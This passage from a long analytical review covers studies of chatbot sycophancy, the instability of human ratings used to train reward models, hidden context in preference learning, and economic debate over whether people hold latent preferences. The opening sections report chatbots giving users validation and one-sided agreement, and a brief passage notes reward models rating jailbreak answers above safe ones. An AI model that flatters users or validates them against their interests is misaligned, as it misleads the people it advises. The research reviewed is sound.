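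The ordinary model was already sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they chatted with it than if they had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the model would push people further apart. People seem to have learned from the facts and counterarguments the model included, since their answers also became more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

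Extra sycophancy weakened this effect, though chatting with the more sycophantic model still didn't drive people further apart than not chatting at all. Participants also found that version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already give close to the amount of validation that users like best.

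Conlon and Schwardmann's result fits with the results from *Science* if approval rises with agreement up to a point and then falls. The *Science* study compared ratings of an AI that sided with the user and one that criticized the user, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an AI that agreed mildly with one that fawned. The subject may matter as well, because people have less of their self-image at stake in an investment than in a quarrel. Many people also have a lot at stake in political issues, and PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme.

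### A mistaken rating or a real wish?

People may give high ratings to AI answers that agree with them because they misjudge the advice, or because they want validation and are glad to get it. If they misjudge the advice, their ratings differ from their latent preferences. If they want validation, their ratings reflect their preferences accurately, even if they would be better off wanting something else.

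High ratings for answers that agree may be a mistake. People usually ask for advice about something they don't know, such as whether they treated a friend badly, so they can't check the answer and instead judge it by how convincing it seems, as they do with long or confident answers. In the live conversations about conflicts, participants were about as likely to describe the chatbot as objective or unbiased when it was told to agree with them (7%) as when it was told to disagree (8%). Few people commented on objectivity, but those who called the agreeing chatbot objective seem to have mistaken its support for impartial judgment. Sharma's workers, who had no feelings to protect, made a similar mistake with the misconceptions.

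One argument that high ratings reflect a real wish for agreement is that people value feeling decent and reasonable, and give time and loyalty to those who help them feel that way. Someone who phones her most supportive friend after an argument knows that she won't get a neutral verdict, and if she gives that conversation five stars, her rating is accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants behaved as if they knew that the chatbot leaned their way and allowed for it, and they still preferred the ordinary version to the more flattering one, which suggests that they weren't simply fooled by agreement.

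A single rating can also combine how pleasant a conversation was with how much good it did. Someone might enjoy a conversation more when a chatbot validates her, but think harder about her own part in a quarrel when it challenges her. A thumbs-up would reflect her enjoyment but not how hard she thought. Even so, thinking harder would not prove that the challenge did her good, or that she would choose it next time.

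Asking people again after telling them more would help separate the two explanations. Suppose 70 of 100 users prefer the validating reply at first, and only 40 still do after learning that the chatbot was instructed to agree with them. The 30 who changed their minds probably based their first rating on a false belief about the advice. The other 40 may really want validation. In the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues revealed the chatbot's instructions only after participants had given their ratings.

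Some of the 30 might have changed their answer only because they were embarrassed to admit they like flattery, so the second question would need to be private. That question also wouldn't show whether the advice worked. To find out, researchers could ask people a month later how the conflict had turned out and which chatbot they would want next time. If those who had the agreeable chatbot had lost more friends and now wanted a franker chatbot, their early ratings would have been a poor guide to what they wanted from the advice. If they had lost friends and still wanted the agreeable chatbot, it would be hard to call their ratings a mistake, though the preference might still not be good for them.

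Asking people again later would still require a comparison group. A man who never apologised to his friend doesn't know how the friend would have responded, and he may remember the chatbot fondly because it spared him from finding out. Randomly assigning people to the agreeable chatbot or a less agreeable one would show whether the agreeable one made them lose more friendships, including ones they didn't know they could have saved. Whether their later judgment should overrule their earlier one depends on which one counts as their true preference.

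## Are ratings of AI answers stable enough to count as preferences?

People sometimes give very different scores to the same AI answer when they rate it more than once. One person in the PRISM dataset rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, scoring it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues argue from cases like this that many ratings don't reflect any preference, and that developers should find out which ones do before deciding how to combine them.

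They sort ratings into four types and recommend a different treatment for each.

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Whatever stood out at that moment | Ask in a better way, and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Careless reading or confusion about the task | Fix the task or screen the raters |
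| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully settled | Train on it |

Researchers tell the types apart by checking whether a person gives the same score again later, or when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Consistency alone doesn't prove that a rating is useful. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean comforting. Both are consistent, but their average score measures neither quality.

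### Scoring the same thing twice

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), nearly 1,400 people rated AI answers on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which the raters didn't see. In PluriHarms, the other dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues used, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100.

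The researchers used embeddings to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

They then classified the 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classed 25 pairs as non-attitudes, including those from the greeting, because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive. They classed four as measurement artefacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for an answer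 that only repeated the user's question. The last pair seemed to reflect a real but unsettled opinion.

PluriHarms has no repeated requests, so the researchers compared seven pairs of similar ones. They judged three pairs equivalent in meaning, and 16.7% of the time a rater's two scores for one of these pairs were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version. In each of the other four pairs, the researchers judged one request more harmful, but raters scored the milder one more than 15 points higher 7.9% of the time.

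### How much of this is instability?

The rates of 19.9% in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the two items were not identical, nearly always because the answers differed. The raters may have liked one answer more. In 106 of the 240 inconsistent PluriHarms pairs, the rater gave a clearly higher score to the request the researchers considered more harmful. Without those pairs, the PluriHarms rate falls to about 20%.

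Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. This is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 19.9%, and the 56% may come from the much larger set of 43,933 pairs they used in a later check. Pairing up the different answers people saw at the start of each conversation would give a similar number, roughly 42,000. If the pairs were made that way, the 56% mostly reflects people giving different scores to different answers, which is the purpose of rating them.

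Even the "equivalent" requests may differ in meaning. On average, raters gave 80 to the reactor request about increasing reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and 65 to the one about maximising power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns. Someone could reasonably think the first sounds more like sabotage. A pair about finding weaknesses in an app is better evidence of instability. Its two versions averaged 48 and 49, but 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Only 5% did so for a pair of harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and with only seven pairs the results may not apply to other subjects.

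Differences in meaning can't explain the different scores in the 44 identical pairs, but the researchers selected those pairs because their scores differed. The 57% classed as non-attitudes therefore can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. All 18 inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, which they take as a sign that their categories are meaningful. That result was close to guaranteed, because they had defined a non-attitude partly by whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

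PRISM's design may also explain some of the 44. Kirk and colleagues showed people up to four answers from different models at the start of a conversation, then two answers from the model they had rated highest in every later turn. Those two answers could be identical, so a person could score the same text twice on one screen. This probably happened with at least some of the published examples. One was a reply to "I disagree. Anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person", which few people would type twice. A rater who sees two identical answers may assume that one has to score higher, and move the sliders apart.

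Kirk and colleagues also found a spike of scores at 50 from sliders that raters hadn't moved. Of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print, four include a score of exactly 50, including the greeting. The person who rated the greeting may have chosen 10 and 100 and left the slider at 50 once, which is still odd but less so than three deliberate scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inattention can't be the whole explanation, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on content and wording. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that a few careless people caused the problem, but a weaker one to the idea that ordinary people pay less attention to some items than to others. Someone who reads a question about abortion carefully may only skim a greeting, and the greeting would then get more erratic scores.

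The study shows that people sometimes give very different scores to the same text, but not how often. It also doesn't show whether they lacked a preference or had one but didn't report it carefully.

### Averages are steadier than individual scores

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared PRISM's original scores with scores from new raters. People who read the answers gave an average score within half a point of the original, while those who listened to them gave scores about 7 points higher. Inconsistency in individual ratings may therefore have little effect on the average, but changing how people receive the answers can shift it.

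### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out inconsistent raters shifted the results in a particular direction. If inconsistency were only random error, leaving them out would make the results more precise without shifting them this way. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The researchers also simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority whether a request was harmful (scored above 50), and they report that removing the less consistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of requests.

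However, the researchers measured inconsistency by grouping requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and dividing how much each person's scores varied within a theme by how much they varied across requests picked at random. Nobody had to score the same request twice, so this doesn't measure whether people would repeat their own scores. Suppose one rater gives four privacy requests 90, 95, 95 and 100, and another gives them 10, 40, 60 and 90. If both use the whole scale elsewhere, the second rater will count as less consistent. But the four requests may range from harmless to dangerous, in which case the second rater has done better at telling them apart.

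This could also explain why the "consistent" raters were harsher. People who consider nearly everything in a sensitive theme very harmful will give scores close to 100, which leaves little room for their scores to vary. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm score was −0.65, and some of that may come from how the researchers measured inconsistency.

Removing the inconsistent raters also shifts the mean rating by less than the abstract reports. The reported shift of over 13 points is the gap between the mean ratings of the consistent and inconsistent halves. If the halves are equal in size, the overall mean lies midway between the two, so removing one half moves it by about 6.6 points.

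In the panel results, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of raters could vote, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half could. With panels this small, chance can also change close verdicts. If 55% of all raters consider a request harmful, two random panels of five will reach opposite verdicts 48% of the time. The researchers repeated the draws many times, which should have removed much of this luck. But the verdicts would also change if the two halves had different standards, so the result shows that the choice of raters matters but doesn't establish that the more consistent half is right.

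Age, politics, education and personality explained almost none of the differences in how consistent raters were, so developers could not easily pick out the inconsistent ones in advance. The raters also did not split into a reliable group and an unreliable one. On average, their scores varied less within a theme than across random requests, so most people were following some pattern.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better statistical model of random error would not be enough, because it would still fail to distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences. But they accept that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting ratings in this way produces better reward models.

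### When scores and comparisons disagree

Changing the task is another way to test whether people have a stable preference. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model of that time, and separately asked which of two answers was better. They then checked whether the higher-scoring answer also won the direct comparison, much as psychologists had compared the prices people put on bets with the choices they made between them.

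They report that the two methods disagreed about 60% of the time, counting every case in which only one method produced a tie. The table breaks down 500 comparisons made by people.

| Result | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both methods favour the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both methods give a tie | 13.3% |
| Only one method gives a tie | 45.0% |
| The methods favour opposite answers | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement comes from ties. A person who gives two answers a 6 may still slightly prefer one, but a seven-point scale is too coarse to show it. Only 14.2% of comparisons were reversals. When both methods produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

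Disagreement between people, rather than the difference between methods, may explain some of those reversals. When four people made the same comparison, one person's choice matched the majority of the other three only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when only one side called a tie. Inconsistent results were also more common when the two answers were close in quality, where we would expect people to waver.

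The rating method still affected which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, all collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. When people judged the results by direct comparison, the picks based on comparisons beat a reference model 45.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the picks based on scores and 33.9% for unselected Alpaca answers. When people judged the results with scores, the two methods improved on unselected answers by almost the same amount, 4.3 points for comparisons and 5.0 for scores. A developer could therefore conclude that training on comparisons is clearly better, or that it makes no difference, depending on how people judged the answers.

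### The same advertisement with and without a label

A preference can be stable in one context and reverse in another. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested where people prefer to see an advertisement in an AI answer. They added a matching advertisement to 258 conversations, placing it before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Twelve students and researchers compared every pair of positions, once with the word "Sponsored" in front of the advertisement and once without.

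The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model that accounts for ties and the order in which people saw the versions. The table shows the scores for overall preference. The scores for the four positions add up to 1, so a position that people neither favoured nor avoided would score 0.25.

| Position of the advertisement | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.13 | 0.18 |
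| Early in the answer | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Late in the answer | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The label changed people's preferred position for the advertisement from late in the answer to the end. Leaving out ties, the scores imply that the late position would beat the end position 56% of the time without the label and 41% of the time with it. That is a shift of about 0.6 on the scale of the logistic choice rule, twice the effect of adding "the freedom" to the question about speeches against religion.

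This is probably not a contradiction. The questions mentioned the advertisement in both conditions, so the label didn't reveal that there was one. But marking a sentence "Sponsored" makes it interrupt the paragraph, and people may reasonably want the interruption at the end. In the terms used for the disease problem and the theatre ticket, the label changes the options as well as their description.

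The preferences were very stable within each condition. When Ai and colleagues randomly split the conversations in half and estimated the scores separately for each half, the reliability was 0.97 without the label and 0.98 with it, where 1 means perfect agreement. A company that tested only unlabelled advertisements would get a highly repeatable result that was wrong for labelled ones. The same 12 people rated both halves, so the test doesn't show that other people would agree with them.

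Automated judges were much less stable. The researchers gave the same comparisons to eight leading AI models, then swapped the order of the two versions without changing their content. On average, the models' verdicts were inconsistent in 31% of comparisons, and even the most stable model was inconsistent in 24%.

### What a reward model does with hidden context

If a developer combined the labelled and unlabelled comparisons without recording which was which, the late position would win about 48% of the time against the end position. That looks like indifference, although people had a preference in both conditions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this problem hidden context. It covers anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions or a passing mood.

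They prove that a standard reward model will then rank answers by their Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons drawn evenly from all possible pairs, and a model that can give each answer any score. The result holds because, when the Bradley–Terry model fits the data as well as it can, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

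This can put an answer first even if most people prefer another. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B has the highest average because everyone prefers it to C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these results scores B about 0.31 above A, which predicts that B would beat A 58% of the time, but A actually beats B 60% of the time. If the developer removes C, which nobody ranks first, only the comparison between A and B remains and A leads, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

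Raters can also exploit this rule. If the 60% who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls from 70% to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A wins with 60%. Their dishonest reports would be consistent, so asking them again would not expose them.

B may still be the better choice. It is nobody's last choice, while 40% of raters put A last. If those 40% strongly dislike A and the rest barely care, B would do more good overall, but comparisons don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US government aid for low-income students. If including the information lowered satisfaction by 1 point for each of the 80% who don't need it and raised it by 20 points for each of the other 20%, average satisfaction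 would rise by 3.2 points, but 80% of users would vote against it.

The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone when context is hidden. However, a standard reward model ranks answers correctly by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently and without favouring any of them. This condition fits raters who waver at random but not the students, because the grant information divides them far more than other advice would.

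Siththaranjan and colleagues also demonstrated the problem on HH-RLHF, where raters had judged some pairs of answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an AI system into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 4% of cases, but it identified helpful answers no better than chance. A model trained only on the helpfulness judgments scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of cases, and a model trained on both did so in 25%.

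Their alternative is a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. The range is wide when judgments of similar answers conflict. When the researchers ranked answers by the low end of this range, the best version rated the harmful answer higher in only 13% of cases. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

A wide range suggests that something is missing from the data but doesn't identify what. If 60 out of 100 raters choose answer A over answer B, the group may consist of 60 people who firmly prefer A and 40 who firmly prefer B, or 100 people who would each choose A 60% of the time. The reward model receives the same votes in both cases. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, because nobody would switch in the first and about 48% would in the second.

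## Is there a latent preference behind the reports?

Repeating a question shows how stable a person's answers are, but not whether a preference lies behind them.

In 1990, Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler used a joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate three views of preferences. The first umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On the first view, preferences exist before anyone asks, and people report them as best they can. On the second, people know their preferences as directly as they know the multiplication table, which is hard to reconcile with answers that change with the wording of the question. On the third, people form their preferences while answering. Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence best fitted the third view. Other researchers think preferences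 start out vague and become stable with experience.

### The case for each view

People clearly make mistakes about things they want. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, mention energy markets where several companies sell the same product at different prices. Customers often fail to choose the cheapest, but nobody concludes that they want to pay more. If customers can prefer a lower price and still choose badly, people might also have preferences that their survey answers misreport. Achen similarly argued that stable political opinions and vague questions were enough to explain unstable answers.

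Slovic argues that when options are complex, important or unfamiliar, people have no "master list" of preferences to consult. They use whatever strategy suits the task, such as adjusting a number they have in mind or looking for a reason they could defend. This would explain both why many inconsistencies occur and which direction they take. In one experiment he describes, people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing, and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. If they thought the programme that saved more lives would have to cost less than its actual $55 million, they should prefer the other one. By this reasoning, only 4% preferred the programme that saved more lives. People who fill in a figure have to trade lives against money, while people who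 choose can go by the more important consideration.

One of those two methods might be faulty, but it isn't obvious which. Slovic also describes people who chose between cleaner air and a better computer and put a price on each. About 41% chose the cleaner air but priced the computer higher. Few people have bought cleaner air, so the participants had no familiar price for it to recall. If people form such values as they answer, survey designers are helping to form them. Slovic and two colleagues recommended that designers accept this and work as "architects" who help people build their values, instead of "archaeologists" who uncover existing ones.

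The economist Charles Plott, who had tried to make preference reversals disappear, proposed in 1996 that people discover their preferences. Brouwer (2012) explains in *Constructed preference stability* that on this view people may be unsure what they want in an unfamiliar market, but they already have stable underlying values that they gradually discover through practice.

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take a position between Slovic's and Plott's. They imagine a man buying his first pushchair, who can't decide whether a heavy one would be better because it is stable or worse because it is hard to steer. A mother who has owned a heavy one is certain she wants a light one. Plott would say the man is about to find out what he wanted all along, whereas Hoeffler and Ariely think he will construct a preference now and rely on it later.

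### Does experience make preferences stable?

Hoeffler and Ariely had 39 students make 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rate all six ovens in the study. They counted a choice as inconsistent if the student later gave a higher rating to another oven that had been on offer. The share of inconsistent choices fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second, and students chose faster as they went on.

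This is some evidence that practice helps, but the students were still far from consistent. Picking one of three ovens at random would contradict the later ratings about two-thirds of the time. Drifting preferences could also explain the improvement, because the students rated the ovens after their last choice, and drift would make their later choices match those ratings better than their earlier ones.

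In another of their experiments, 84 students judged unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the payment for listening. Some began with hard choices, such as whether to put up with a louder noise for more money. Others began with easy ones, where the noises were identical but one paid less. Everyone then compared a new set of noises in pairs and rated them. Students who had begun with easy choices were more confident in their preferences. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that these students were also less consistent, although the total number of inconsistent choices did not differ significantly between the two groups. Either way, the more confident students were not more consistent, so feeling sure of a preference is weak evidence that it is stable.

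Brouwer tested stability over a longer period by asking Dutch households about protecting parts of the North Sea. In a postal survey, people said whether they would pay a stated amount of extra tax every year for ten years. Some considered one amount and others considered two in succession. About two weeks later, some respondents answered the same questions by telephone. Brouwer used the answers to estimate the average amount people would pay each year.

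| Answers used | Postal survey | By telephone | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One amount, from people who saw only one | €187 | €163 | −12.7% |
| First amount, from people who saw two | €142 | €137 | −3.2% |
| Both amounts, from people who saw two | €109 | €108 | −1.6% |

The estimates changed less among people who had considered two amounts, as Plott's view predicts. But none of the changes was statistically significant, and the group that saw one amount had only 89 people. Memory may also explain much of the stability, since only 10% of those who had seen two amounts said they had forgotten their reply to the first.

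Brouwer also took another result as evidence that practice removes the questionnaire's influence. Based on replies to the first amount alone, people who said the questionnaire had influenced them would pay €93, and people who said it had not would pay €65. Based on replies to both amounts, the figures were €98 and €92, which are not significantly different. But the gap narrowed because the figure for people who reported no influence rose by €27. If practice had removed the questionnaire's influence, the figure for people who reported an influence should have fallen.

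Markets provide stronger evidence that people can become consistent. Slovic reports that economists finally eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The traders may have discovered what they wanted, or just learned a rule that avoided the penalties. An experiment could test this by first showing groups of people different, randomly chosen prices and then giving them plenty of practice. The groups should end up with similar valuations if they are discovering existing preferences, but their valuations should remain different if they are building habits around the first price, even if everyone becomes perfectly consistent.

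Even if everyone eventually agreed, that would not prove they had wanted the same thing from the start. Hoeffler and Ariely point out that many people begin with light, sweet beers and come to prefer bitter ones. A beginner who dislikes bitter beer is right about what she enjoys at the time, and drinking more of it changes her taste.

### From conflicting answers to no preference

The argument that failures of invariance show there is no latent preference has five steps:

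1. A latent preference between two options stays the same however someone asks about it.
2. Equivalent ways of asking lead people to rank the same options differently, and too systematically for chance to explain.
3. So at least one of the answers does not accurately report a latent preference.
4. Nothing apart from the answers themselves makes one of them the accurate report.
5. So there is no latent preference between those options.

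Some critics deny that conflicting answers rank the same options. Infante and colleagues describe a man called Joe who chooses whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. Drawing on the economist Michael Bacharach, they note that Joe might see his options as "the cake at the front" and "the fruit at the back". His choices then conflict only if someone else insists that cake is the same option wherever it is on the counter. This defence makes Joe consistent, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether he prefers cake to fruit. Plott's followers can accept that beginners give conflicting answers but deny that experienced people do.

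People who believe that preferences are stable but reported with error will mostly object to the fourth step. They can point to further evidence, such as a test using choices between bets and cash, which found that most preference reversals came from people overpricing long shots. Supporters of constructed preferences can reply that this test treated the choices as the correct measure of preference.

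Being unable to tell which answer is accurate doesn't show that there is no accurate answer. Two faulty scales may disagree about a parcel's weight, but the parcel still has one. However, that weight also explains how hard the parcel is to lift and what it costs to post. It is hard to see what a supposed preference would explain if it made no difference to anything a person said or did.

The argument also applies only to options that people rank inconsistently. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted at least $7.12 to give it back, while students who could choose between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. These figures leave it unclear whether a typical student would prefer a mug or $5, but they give no reason to doubt that the student would prefer $20 to a mug. Failures of invariance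 are therefore better evidence that people's rankings have gaps than that people have no rankings.

### Counting only the choices that agree

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to rank options using people's choices without having to rank every pair. They distinguish the options from "ancillary conditions", such as the layout of a cafeteria counter, which may affect a choice but which an adviser treats as irrelevant to what is good for the person. One option ranks above another only if the person's choices between them do not conflict when these conditions change.

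Suppose a student would not sell her mug for less than $7, but if she didn't own it, would take any amount over $3 instead. In both situations, she prefers the mug to $2 but would take $8 over the mug. Bernheim and Rangel's rule therefore ranks the mug above $2 and below $8, but does not rank it against $5. Discovering another framing effect can widen this gap between $3 and $7 but cannot narrow it.

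Bernheim and Rangel suggest reducing the gaps by discarding choices people made when something impaired their ability to pay attention, process information or carry out their plans. If the student was distracted when she set her selling price, only her other choice would count, and $5 would rank above the mug. But neither owning a mug nor lacking one is obviously an impairment, so this rule often won't resolve the conflict.

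Goldin and Reck point out that researchers usually see each person choose in only one context, so they can't tell whose choices depend on the context. They add that the rule gives no information about what those people want.

### Estimating what consistent people want

Goldin and Reck's solution is to estimate preferences for a group without identifying which of its members are consistent. Suppose a website shows half its visitors a form with option X already selected, and the other half a form with the alternative selected. On the first form 70% choose X, and on the second 50% do. If selecting an option in advance never puts people off it, then, as in the earlier data-sharing example, 50% of visitors always choose X, 30% never do and 20% keep whichever option is already selected. Among the 80% who are consistent, 50/80, or 62.5%, choose X.

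Treating 62.5% as the share of consistent visitors who prefer X requires four assumptions:

- The form does not affect which option people would prefer to end up with.
- Which form people see is unrelated to what they would choose, as when the website assigns the forms at random.
- People who would choose the same option on both forms prefer that option.
- The form never pushes anyone away from the option it favours.

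The third assumption fails if people make the same mistake in both contexts. An employee might always decline a pension because he gives too little thought to old age, and the method would count him as not wanting one. If the fourth assumption fails, the method can only show that at least 62.5% of the consistent visitors prefer X.

With all four assumptions, between 50% and 70% of all visitors prefer X. Without the fourth, the range is 20% to 100%. For example, 20% of visitors might always choose X, 50% might choose whatever the form suggests, and 30% might choose the opposite. Then 70% would also choose X on one form and 50% on the other, but only 20% of visitors would have shown what they want.

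To narrow the range, researchers need to know something about the people who follow the form. If these people want X as often as everyone else, 62.5% of the whole population wants X. If they don't, researchers could look for something that makes people more consistent without changing what they want, such as more time. Suppose that with more time, 64% choose X on the form that favours it and 54% on the other. Another 10% of visitors have then become consistent, with 4% of all visitors choosing X and 6% the alternative. This group chooses X less often than the visitors who were consistent all along, and the range for the whole population shrinks to between 54% and 64%.

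Goldin and Reck applied their method to a large American health care and insurance company. When new employees had to sign up for the pension plan, 49.1% joined. When the company enrolled them automatically, 85.9% stayed in. If the default never pushed anyone toward the opposite choice, 63.2% of employees would have chosen the same thing under either default, and 77.7% of those preferred to be in the plan. The estimate of how many employees overall preferred the plan depends heavily on what else one assumes.

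| Assumption about the employees | Share who prefer to be in the plan |
|---|---|
| Some may do the opposite of the default | 35% to 100% |
| Nobody does the opposite of the default | 49% to 86% |
| Also, consistent employees are at least as keen on the plan as the others | 49% to 78% |
| Instead, employees of the same pay, age, sex and race are equally keen, whether or not they follow the default | 75% |
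| Instead, employees override the default only if they have enough to gain | 69% |

The assumption that consistent employees are keener on the plan has some support, because in groups where more employees were consistent, a higher share of the consistent ones preferred it. Both of the single estimates suggest that a clear majority wanted the plan. But if people who follow the default have no preference until the form creates one, then, as Goldin and Reck accept, there is nothing to estimate beyond the share of consistent employees who preferred it.

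### The "inner rational agent"

Many economists try to work out what inconsistent people would choose if they made no mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal for a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient, who once gave conflicting answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits a version of prospect theory to those answers to estimate how far the patient misjudges probabilities and how much more they care about losses than gains. The doctor then removes those two effects and acts on the preferences that remain.

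This gives the patient's true preference only if the patient has consistent values underneath the biases. Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have tried to explain how the shell works, but nobody has explained how the agent inside could form a complete and consistent ranking.

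Infante and colleagues ask us to imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but perfect information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may still not settle which is better for him overall, and he may feel drawn to whichever is at the front, as Joe does. They can't find any principle of reasoning that he would break by going along with that feeling. If SuperReasoner had to be consistent, he could pick a ranking arbitrarily, but there would be no reason to say that Joe had held that ranking all along.

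This criticism is strongest where neither answer is clearly a mistake. In a field experiment that Infante and colleagues cite, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. It seems odd for today's hunger to affect next week's snack, but that doesn't show whether an apple or a chocolate bar was the right choice. In the energy market, by contrast, we can see without assuming an inner agent that paying less for the same product is clearly better.

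Defenders of preference purification have replied in several ways. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist could use structural rationality as a standard for correcting someone's preferences without making the strange assumption that a perfect reasoner exists inside them. But a set of preferences can often be made consistent in more than one way. For example, a person could consistently value the mug at either $3 or $7 in both situations.

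Thoma (2021) argues in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* that Bernheim and Rangel's approach survives the criticism if economists rethink why they should respect people's choices. Their basic rule seems less exposed, since it relies on choices people make and leaves the conflicting ones unranked. Discarding "suspect" choices is harder to defend, because it requires a view about what good reasoning looks like. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) also answers Sugden's objections and criticises his alternative, which judges economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. Sugden (2021) maintains that most of this work still relies on an inner rational agent. Infante and colleagues concede in *'On the Econ within'* that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

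### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the difficulty would remain even with unlimited data. They suppose that an observer knows exactly what a person would do in every possible situation. This complete description of behaviour is called a policy, π. It results from two things that the observer can't see. The reward function, R, describes how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the policy:

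p(R) = π

The observer knows the person's behaviour π and has to work out the planner p and the reward function R. But for any reward function, there is a planner that fits the behaviour. To see this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the person wants. Then p(R) = π for every R, so the behaviour doesn't rule out any preferences.

Suppose a woman always orders tea instead of coffee. She may want tea and be good at getting what she wants. She may want coffee and always pick whatever she wants least. Or she may want neither and order tea by reflex. All three accounts predict the same orders. Asking her doesn't help, because saying "I prefer tea" is also behaviour, and each account can be made to fit it.

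Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. If the woman orders by reflex, that program needs little more than the code for her behaviour. We can also turn the sensible account into one where she wants coffee and always picks what she wants least, by reversing both her wants and how her planner acts on them. Together the two reversals leave her behaviour unchanged and add almost nothing to the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell a preference from its opposite. These results hold for any programming language in which steps such as reversing a reward function are short.

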